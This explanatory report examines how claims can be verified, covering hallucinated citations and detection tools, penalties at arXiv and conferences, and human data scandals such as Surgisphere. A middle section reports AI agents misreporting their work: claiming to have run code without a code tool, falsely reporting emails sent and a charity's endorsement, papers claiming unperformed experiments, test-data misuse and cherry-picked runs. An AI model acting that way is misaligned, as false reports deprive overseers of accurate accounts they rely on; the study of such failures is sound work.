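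Peer review catches few of these references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It reported 100 hallucinated citations, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari explains that GPTZero's page gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, but its table lists 53, about 1% of those accepted. GPTZero's staff confirmed the cases by hand, but the company has a commercial interest in finding them.

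Sakai and colleagues, who were not selling such a product, found a similar problem in papers from three conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and their workshops. The number of papers with at least one hallucinated citation rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59%. These are minimum figures, because the initial screening covered mainly references that mentioned arXiv or these conferences.

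Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published versions.

### What the detection tools miss

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong identifiers and mismatched authors as well as invented references. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, calculated from their results.

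| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged about three-quarters of both the bad and the sound references, so its flags did not help tell them apart. HalRef is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document.

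False alarms matter more when fakes are rare. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, 1,000 references would contain about four hallucinated ones. With the error rates from this test, RefChecker would flag those four and about 505 sound references. A person would still have to check every flagged reference, so such a tool mainly helps by clearing the other half of the list.

### Sources that exist but do not support the claim

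Checking whether a source exists is easier than checking what it says. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with links to their sources. A program extracted each claim and its link, then tried to open the page. If the page opened, another language model judged whether it was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim.

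For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159, but its sources supported 48% of its claims.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls (searches and other actions) that an agent could make from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked. They suspect that a model mixes up facts from different pages when it has to combine too many.

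Onweller and colleagues' method may understate how often sources support the claims that cite them. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judging model was unsure. The program also assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, some of which may not have been based on that source. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Even so, *OpenBioRQ*, which used a different set of questions, also found that many citations to real works supported the claim only partly or not at all.

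To check an attribution, a verifier has to find the relevant passage, read enough around it to understand it, and compare it with the exact claim. A paper that reports a 77% repair rate on small programs, for example, does not support a claim about all software. A verifier who can see only the title and abstract cannot make this check unless the abstract contains the point.

### When the source is behind a paywall

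In their test, Onweller and colleagues counted paywalled pages as failed links, just like pages that did not exist. This made little difference for models whose links nearly all worked, but as a general rule it would penalize claimants for citing subscription journals.

Wikipedia takes the opposite approach. Under its verifiability policy, editors should not reject a reliable source just because it is difficult or expensive to obtain, whether it is behind a paywall, only in print, or in an archive. This is because the policy counts a claim as verifiable if people can check it against a reliable source, even if a particular reader cannot do so immediately or for free. An editor without access can ask someone who has it. If editors disagree about whether the source supports the text, the policy encourages whoever has the source to provide the relevant quotation. A rule that accepted only free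 web pages would exclude many specialist books and journals, which are often the best sources on a subject.

The policy requires a source to be published, meaning made available to the public in some form. This rules out the agent's internal log but not its paywalled paper.

This openness to hard-to-reach sources can also let invented ones through. From 2007 to 2012, Wikipedia carried an article about the "Bicholim conflict", a seventeenth-century war in India that never happened. Its main sources were books that did not exist. An editor exposed the hoax by trying to find them.

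A verifier can apply Wikipedia's rule with less trust by checking separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the paywalled paper has a publisher's page and a DOI record that match the reference, the verifier can accept that it exists. It can then ask the agent for the sentence that gives the repair rate and its page number. The agent could invent the quotation, but anyone with a subscription could expose it, so the request makes a false claim riskier. Until someone with access has checked the passage, the verifier knows only that the paper exists.

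### Penalties for invented references

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. FlowingData (2026) reproduces part of his statement, in which he holds every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references, leftover comments from the model, and placeholder data that was never replaced with real results. In the post, which 404 Media quotes, Dietterich argued that if a paper contains such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

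The librarian Aaron Tay points out that this announcement appeared in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. He says it also required authors, after the ban, to have their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a more flexible practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases, typically for three submissions. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but would not suspend thousands of people in a large physics collaboration because one member posted a bad paper.

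Conferences have their own penalties:

- ACL 2026 rejected papers that it had already accepted. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks had found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. ACL later decided that the authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process.
- EMNLP 2026 rejected 258 submissions with 1,166 authors over references that it could not verify, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒*, a blog post by a company that sells writing software. GPTZero, which screened the papers, says that a single such reference may lead to rejection and bar every author from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.
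- NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication, even after the conference, if the authors used references from a language model without checking them.
- ICLR, another large AI conference, rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it, and warns that such use often produces hallucinated references. Fortune (2026) reports that it has hired GPTZero to check future submissions.

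According to GPTZero, EMNLP's standard is whether a reference is "unverifiable", a term that could also describe a genuine but obscure work. Senior members of the program committee therefore examine each flagged reference before the conference acts. Authors who cite an obscure work can protect themselves by keeping a scan of its title page or a link to a library record.

Researchers disagree about what one fake reference reveals about the rest of a paper. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, asks whether conferences should reject such papers, retract them or let the authors correct them. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors may have copied the false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. But an author who copied it still cited a work without opening it, so Dietterich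 has good reason to suspect carelessness elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues offer some support for this suspicion. The rate of hallucinated citations was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though moderators don't systematically check references. This difference doesn't show that the experiments in any particular paper are false.

Enforcement is likely to be uneven. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported arXiv's ban but doubted that arXiv could police so many papers. Sigurðsson said that detection tools soon go out of date as language models improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures. Journals have been slow to correct papers even after someone identifies the fakes. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained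 uncorrected.

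## How often do AI agents report work they did not do?

Public catalogues help a verifier catch an invented reference, but no catalogue lists the experiments an AI agent has run. To check an agent's claims about its own work, a verifier has to compare the report with the agent's code, logs and result files.

In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, an early study of an OpenAI model. The version Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop and defended the claim when questioned. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so the transcripts show that it recurred but do not give a rate. Newer models have long since replaced o3, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

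Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* collects similar cases from the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails for its online store and set up web pages for it. A fan later wrote to point out that none of this had happened. The charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built, but one agent told the others that the charity had "validated" it. After dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of validation. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent's written reasoning stated an intention to lie. These are selected anecdotes about older models, but the Heifer emails show how a false report can grow as agents repeat and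 summarize each other's claims.

Ding and colleagues cite a small experiment called EviBound, in which an agent guided only by written instructions claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. Claims matched results when the system itself required a check before accepting them.

### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted each problem, with the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers relaunched it up to five times. Each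 of the 135 submissions consisted of a paper, its code and the execution logs.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of yes-or-no questions about integrity written for that problem. The questions included whether the numbers in the paper could be traced to the logs and whether the code used the method the paper described. The agents' instructions set out these requirements in advance. A submission passed a question if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it did, and it failed the integrity check if it failed any question.

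By this standard, 114 of the 135 submissions failed. Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven categories, and one submission could fall into several.

| What the judge found | Submissions, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims completed work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used test data while developing its method | 23 |
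| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares itself with | 15 |
| The code contains typed-in results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

The third row is the closest to a direct measure of how often agents report work they did not do. According to the judge, about half of the submissions claimed work the agent had not done. The rate varied widely between agents.

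| Agent | Passed the integrity check, of 15 | Share of integrity questions passed | Claimed work it had not done, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 |

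The top three agents claimed work they had not done in 7 of their 45 submissions, and the other six did so in 61 of 90. A verifier who needs a track record before trusting an agent should therefore look for that model's own record, because an average across agents would greatly overstate the rate of false claims for some and understate it for others.

The pass-or-fail figures also depend on how many questions a submission has to pass. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the judge's decisions and counted 2,376 integrity questions, or about 18 per submission. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each of 18 questions, and its errors were independent, it would pass all of them only 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its questions, but only 4 of its 15 submissions had no failures. When Lee and colleagues required a submission to pass only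 90% of the questions, 31 of the top three agents' 45 submissions passed. The other six agents still had no passing submissions, so the requirement to pass every question does not explain their results.

The individual failures range from small to serious. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Another paper included a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether they matched the code and 38% of the questions about whether their numbers traced to the records. They failed about 1% of the questions designed to catch more blatant cheating, such as typed-in results or code taken from elsewhere.

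The instructions required files such as a dated plan and separate training logs for each run. In a separate check on completeness, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, so even a verifier with full access to an agent's files would often have lacked some of the evidence it needed.

### How an agent comes to believe its own report

Lee and colleagues also read the step-by-step records of 64 runs. In 58, they found that the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 21, the agent had replaced required work with something smaller without permission.

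In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, using the first program's list of expected runs. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. The agent kept relying on that count in later reviews.

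Claude Opus 4.8 made a simpler mistake on another problem. It searched its finished paper for double question marks, which mark unresolved references, and found none. The program for extracting the paper's text was not installed, so the search had nothing to examine. When the agent noticed, it searched again with another program and found six.

In both runs, the agent had reason to think its work was complete. A verifier who asked the first agent whether it had finished all its experiments would have received a sincere-sounding yes and a log that supported it. Someone had to compare the list of completed runs with the original plan to find the error.

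### How much depends on the judge

The figure of 114 comes from one AI judge, which is the same model as the highest-scoring agent. Lee and colleagues ran the judge four times on each of 52 submissions, and it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. They also asked the scientists to review some of the AI-written papers. The automated grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its scientific goal. But the scientists did not audit the logs, so their agreement does little to confirm the integrity verdicts.

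Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions with the same questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. No human experts settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Both judges found the fewest failures among OpenAI's agents, more among Anthropic's, and the most among the open-weight agents (those whose developers publish the model itself). This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra came first only because it was grading itself. The Claude judge was more lenient than the official judge towards all three groups, and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the differences in leniency between groups could be due to chance. Even the Claude judge failed 18 of the 30 submissions, so the failure rate is high under either judge, though the exact figure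 depends on which one is used.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity failure can be fabrication or misattribution, and the two need different remedies. Better record-keeping would do little to stop an agent that makes up its results, but it could help one that copies the wrong line from a results file.

To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and compared each with the agent's files by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 did not appear anywhere in support of the claim. They had deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the agent's files but come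 from the wrong place.

The wrong sources were sometimes close to the right ones. One paper gave the new method's score as 0.9992, but this was the score of the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as the error itself.

Other matches look more like coincidence. One paper reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, and the only matching value was in a line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count this as a number from the wrong source, but the agent could equally have invented it and matched the timer by chance.

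Such coincidences happen easily because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers. The researchers tested this by changing the last digits of reported values, and about 88% of the resulting false numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and the labelling rules could count it as misattributed, so four in five is an upper estimate of true misattribution. The researchers report only a few matches with unrelated lines, which suggests that many of the 47 are real mix-ups, but a value from another dataset could also match by chance.

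Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved the results, so these numbers don't prove fabrication either.

The sample also left out whole numbers, because most of them are counts, dates or labels. This excluded claims about how much work the agent did, such as "400 rounds of training" or "ten repeated runs". Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical integrity failure in this benchmark is misattribution. Their labels support this for measured results, but do not show how often agents invented the work itself. Better evidence of that is the judge's finding of 68 submissions in which agents claimed work they had not done.

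### Tracing a number to its source

A verifier with access to the files might search them for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this search accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. They built a checker that uses fixed rules, not a language model, and also tests whether each number belongs to the result the paper describes.

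1. The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It records the words around each one, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, along with the words that identify them, such as a column heading or the text of a log line. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside large blocks of raw data.
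3. It finds the entries that match the reported number after rounding. A reported 8.04% can match either 8.04 or 0.0804.
4. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each entry, and keeps the highest score.
5. It repeats the process with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score in the fourth step is

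s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E is the set attached to the entry. The top of the fraction counts the words they share. Suppose C has six words and E has four, and they share three. Together they contain seven different words, so the score is 3 / (√7 × √6), or 0.46. If the entry were a log line of 40 words that shared the same three, the score would fall to 0.19. This prevents a long, general line from matching every claim.

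The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. It labels the number untraced if no usable entry has the right value, and unattributed if there is a matching value but no convincing source.

One submitted paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw sensor data into a more useful form. The value 0.1000 occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would find a match. But the highest-scoring entry was a setting in a training configuration, and its score of 0.11 was just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human annotators agreed that 0.1000 was in the files but was not the encoder's result. Another paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits and had a matching entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The checker certified this number because the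 entry scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source. In the part of the sample reserved for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. The annotators belonged to the research team but did not see the checker's verdicts while labelling.

The checker certified only about a quarter of all claims. Annotators judged most of the rest traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample), so rejecting every uncertified claim would have discarded many sound ones. The checker missed some traceable claims because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, and others because a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the correct one.

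The final test's figures imply that a traceable number is roughly ten times as likely to receive a certificate as an untraceable one. This estimate is rough because the checker wrongly certified only two numbers. A missing certificate is weak evidence that a number is untraceable, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. If a verifier is initially 64% confident that a number is traceable, about the average implied by the test, a certificate raises that confidence to about 95%, while a missing certificate lowers it only to about 55%.

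Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and candidate entries that the annotators saw. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of which were real values from the wrong source. The checker accepted 7 of the 53. On the claims that the researchers had not used to tune any of the methods, the model and the checker both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable.

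The researchers then ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from only four submissions, because the checker could not process many of the largest sets of files.

Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Only two or three of the judge's questions per submission were about whether numbers were traceable, so the judge may have focused on the main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reported those correctly but left many other numbers hard to trace. They read 14 of its uncertified claims and found some sound numbers in crowded sentences and others that appeared in no file, but they consider the sample too small to settle the question.

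They recommend that agents insert numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors and leave a link for a verifier to follow, but an agent could still insert the wrong entry.

### Results in other settings

All of these rates come from one benchmark of long projects in computational science, and other studies have found very different rates. Lee and colleagues found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of tasks in MLR-Bench, an earlier test of agents on machine-learning research. That figure includes experiments the agents ran badly as well as ones they invented.

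Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe how agents in InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by Owen, did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Because the results came from real runs, tracing them to their source would not reveal the problem. Once Owen removed the selection that the rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

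*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides the main counterevidence. Its researchers had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, then reviewed the agents' papers, code and results. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. They also supplied a script to reproduce every result.

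During that work, the main agent delegated tasks to subagents, and the researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had specific instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft. Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but someone who read only those papers would not have known that subagents had produced false results.

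A verifier can also use a separate agent to check the finished work. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that inspects the code behind a paper and then runs parts of it to see whether the results support the paper's claims. Like the checker, ReAgent needs the artifacts, so a verifier cannot use it when the claimant provides only the finished paper.

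## What has happened when results rested on data nobody else could examine?

Human researchers also publish results without the underlying data, and those results can spread widely before anyone tests them. In 2020 a US company called Surgisphere supplied hospital records for two studies of COVID-19, one in *The Lancet* and one in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about AI in materials research, based on data from an unnamed company. In both cases, people repeated or acted on findings they could not check against the records.

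### The Surgisphere papers

The *Lancet* paper appeared on 22 May 2020. It covered 96,032 hospital patients on six continents and reported about 30% excess deaths with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, malaria drugs that doctors were testing against COVID-19. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. The UK regulator asked for a pause in all trials of the drug, and France halted its trials and changed its national recommendation.

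Readers could not see the patient records, but they could compare the printed totals with public figures. James Watson, a statistician, and well over a hundred other researchers did so within a week. Their open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020), lists ten problems. The paper reported more deaths at five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded in that period. Its figures implied that its African hospitals had treated nearly 25% of the continent's cases and seen 40% of its deaths, while running electronic monitors able to detect a few seconds of abnormal heart rhythm. It also reported that 49 patients in Australia had taken chloroquine and 50 had taken hydroxychloroquine, although chloroquine is hard to get there and doctors need the regulator's authorization to give it.

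Surgisphere answered that it had classed one Asian hospital as Australian by mistake. *The Lancet* printed a correction and said the findings had not changed. Watson told *The BMJ* (*Covid-19*, 2020) that the correction addressed only one of the ten concerns.

The company's earlier paper in the *New England Journal*, on heart disease and blood-pressure drugs in 8,910 COVID-19 patients, had the same weakness. According to a second open letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results* (2020), Surgisphere reported 346 confirmed cases from three Turkish hospitals by 15 March, but Turkey's health ministry had counted only 191 in the entire country by 18 March. The paper also included 706 patients from seven British hospitals at a time when no London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases. Readers could have found these discrepancies on the day the paper came out by checking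 it against figures on government websites.

Most readers relied on the journals, which relied on the authors. But Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) later admitted in *Retraction* that not all of the second paper's authors had seen the raw data. Editors, reviewers and most of the authors were therefore trusting a single company, whose founder, Sapan Desai, was a co-author of both papers. When critics asked for the data, the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, replied that agreements with governments and hospitals did not allow sharing. The authors also declined to name the contributing hospitals.

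With Desai's consent, Mehra and two of his co-authors on the *Lancet* paper then commissioned independent reviewers to establish where the database entries came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an audit of the company, because this would breach client agreements and confidentiality. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors asked for a retraction because they could no longer vouch for the data. Both journals had retracted by 5 June.

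Neither retraction notice states that anyone invented the data. Hospitals do impose confidentiality terms, so a refusal on those grounds would have been ambiguous on its own. But this company refused after its totals had conflicted with national counts, and when two prominent papers were at risk. If its contracts were genuine, it had strong reason to find a way to show them to someone.

*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. *Learning from a retraction* (2020), by the Lancet Group's editors, requires more than one author to have accessed and verified the data. If the research is a partnership with a company, one of those authors must be an academic. According to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a study of a large patient dataset must also have at least one reviewer who understands such data. The first rule would have forced Mehra or another academic either to open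 the database or to discover that they could not, but it still leaves the checking to a paper's own authors.

### The MIT paper on AI and materials

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, appeared on arXiv in November 2024. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers, some of whom worked with an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025), the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations. Newspapers covered the paper, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

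Readers had less to check the results against than in the Surgisphere case, because governments count deaths from an epidemic but nobody publishes a count of the new materials that an unnamed company invents. They could only judge whether the results were plausible, which required knowledge of the industry. After the paper was discredited, a materials scientist and a professor of materials chemistry each pointed out warning signs in the text. The paper's early readers were mostly economists and journalists, who were poorly equipped to notice them. They could judge the paper by the author's university and a footnote thanking the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, but such an acknowledgement does not show that the people thanked have examined the data.

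TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits* (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a computer scientist with experience in materials science took doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. They alerted MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May the university published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same in a joint statement. MIT had directed the author to withdraw the paper from arXiv, which normally accepts such requests only from authors. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper.

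MIT has kept the outcome of the review secret, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so anyone who now disbelieves the paper is relying on evidence they cannot check either. There are still good reasons to believe MIT. It could question its own student, which outside readers could not, and its announcement embarrassed the university and two of its best-known professors. A university would rarely publish such a statement about a sound paper. But MIT did not say in the statement whether the data were invented, altered or taken from somewhere else.

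The *Lancet* paper lasted two weeks and the MIT paper about six months. One likely reason for the difference is that some of Surgisphere's claims could be checked against public statistics.

### What happens when someone asks

Both papers came under scrutiny because they were famous. For ordinary papers, the usual safeguard is a statement that the data are available on request, and several teams have tested whether requesters receive the data.

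Miyakawa followed up 40 manuscripts that he had rejected, or that their authors had withdrawn, after he asked for raw data. Other journals later published 14 of them. Twelve of those appeared in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers, so he asked each paper's authors for the data behind one figure. Ten groups did not reply. One sent data for a single sample per condition instead of the expected six. Another declined, saying that the data contained further novel findings, which puzzled Miyakawa because he had asked only for images of laboratory membranes.

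Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, ran a much larger test of whether researchers share data when they have said they will. They took all 3,556 articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these, the authors had indicated that they would share their data. When the team wrote to ask for it, only 254 replied, and 123 sent data.

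A formal policy on data sharing may do little to make data available. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (2022) compared 65 trials from before an international policy on data sharing statements with 65 from after it. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. The teams behind five of the later trials had promised data on request, but none of them answered.

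For *Data sharing statements* (2025), Archer, Barks and colleagues emailed 419 authors of clinical studies who had offered data on request. Their abstract reports that 31% "ultimately provided access", which is misleading. The 31% refers to 43 of the 137 authors who replied, and those 43 are about 10% of everyone contacted. The researchers also asked only whether authors were able and willing to share, and did not ask them to send any data.

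Requests from specialists in the same field are sometimes more successful. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) reviews the requests a team sent to brain-imaging researchers while combining results across papers.

| Study | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Miyakawa | Raw data for one figure, from authors of 12 published papers | 1 sent partial data |
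| Gabelica and colleagues | Data that the authors of 1,792 articles had said they would share | 14% replied, 7% sent data |
| *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* | Data from 130 surgical trials, most without any promise to share | 3% made data available |
| Archer and colleagues | Willingness to share, from 419 authors who had offered data on request | 33% replied, 10% agreed without conditions |
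| *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* | Data or information for combined analyses of brain-imaging studies | 52% replied, 29% contributed something relevant |

Authors who promise to share their data and then don't are seldom penalized. *Promised Data Unavailable?* (2026) was written by researchers who asked for the data behind a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* and got no answer for almost six months. When they complained, the journal replied that it encourages data sharing but does not require it. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) reports on a paper in *PLOS Medicine* whose authors call monitoring "almost non-existent" at most journals.

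### What editors find when the data arrive

The best-known evidence that hidden data can conceal serious problems comes from *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), by John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal. He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal over about three years. He had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of them, but only the manuscript, with its averages and summary tables, for the other 373.

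| | With patient data | Without patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged beyond rescue ("zombie" trials) | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Someone who invents patients may copy a block of rows in a spreadsheet and paste it further down. A reader with the spreadsheet can find the repeated rows, but a reader with only a summary table sees averages that can look normal. If false data were as common among the 373 trials as among the 153, about 160 of the 373 would have contained some. Carlisle found false data in six.

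That comparison probably overstates the difference. The journal chose which spreadsheets to request partly on suspicion, so the 153 trials were likely worse than average. Carlisle also judged the trials himself, knowing which came with data, and he counted impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, though these can be honest mistakes. Even so, suspicion alone does not explain how he could condemn 40 trials when he had the patient data, because reading the manuscript more carefully would not have revealed rows copied within a spreadsheet.

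### Why a refusal proves little

Together, these results do not show that most authors who withhold data have something to hide, though Miyakawa came close to concluding this. In his informal Twitter poll, about 53% of 227 life scientists guessed that more than two-thirds of such manuscripts rested on fabricated data, which he calculated would mean at least 26 of his 40. He acknowledged that the answers were closer to gut feeling than evidence.

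However, when nearly all authors fail to send their data, one author's failure to do so is almost no evidence that the data are false. Suppose that 5% of the 1,792 articles in the study by Gabelica and colleagues, or about 90, rested on false data, and that none of their authors sent anything. In all, 1,669 authors sent nothing, so about 1,579 of them would have had genuine data. Learning that an author did not send data would raise the probability of false data only from 5% to 5.4%.

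Of the 26 authors who refused Archer and colleagues' request for data outright, ten cited ethical or legal restrictions and four cited intellectual property. Others said they were still using the data, were concerned about confidentiality or lacked the time. Another 49 said they would share under certain conditions, and over half of them also mentioned ethical or legal limits. These explanations cannot be checked either, but many are plausible for clinical research, where patients may never have consented to wider use of their records. Archer and colleagues add that some authors may promise data because they fear that an open refusal would count against their manuscript.

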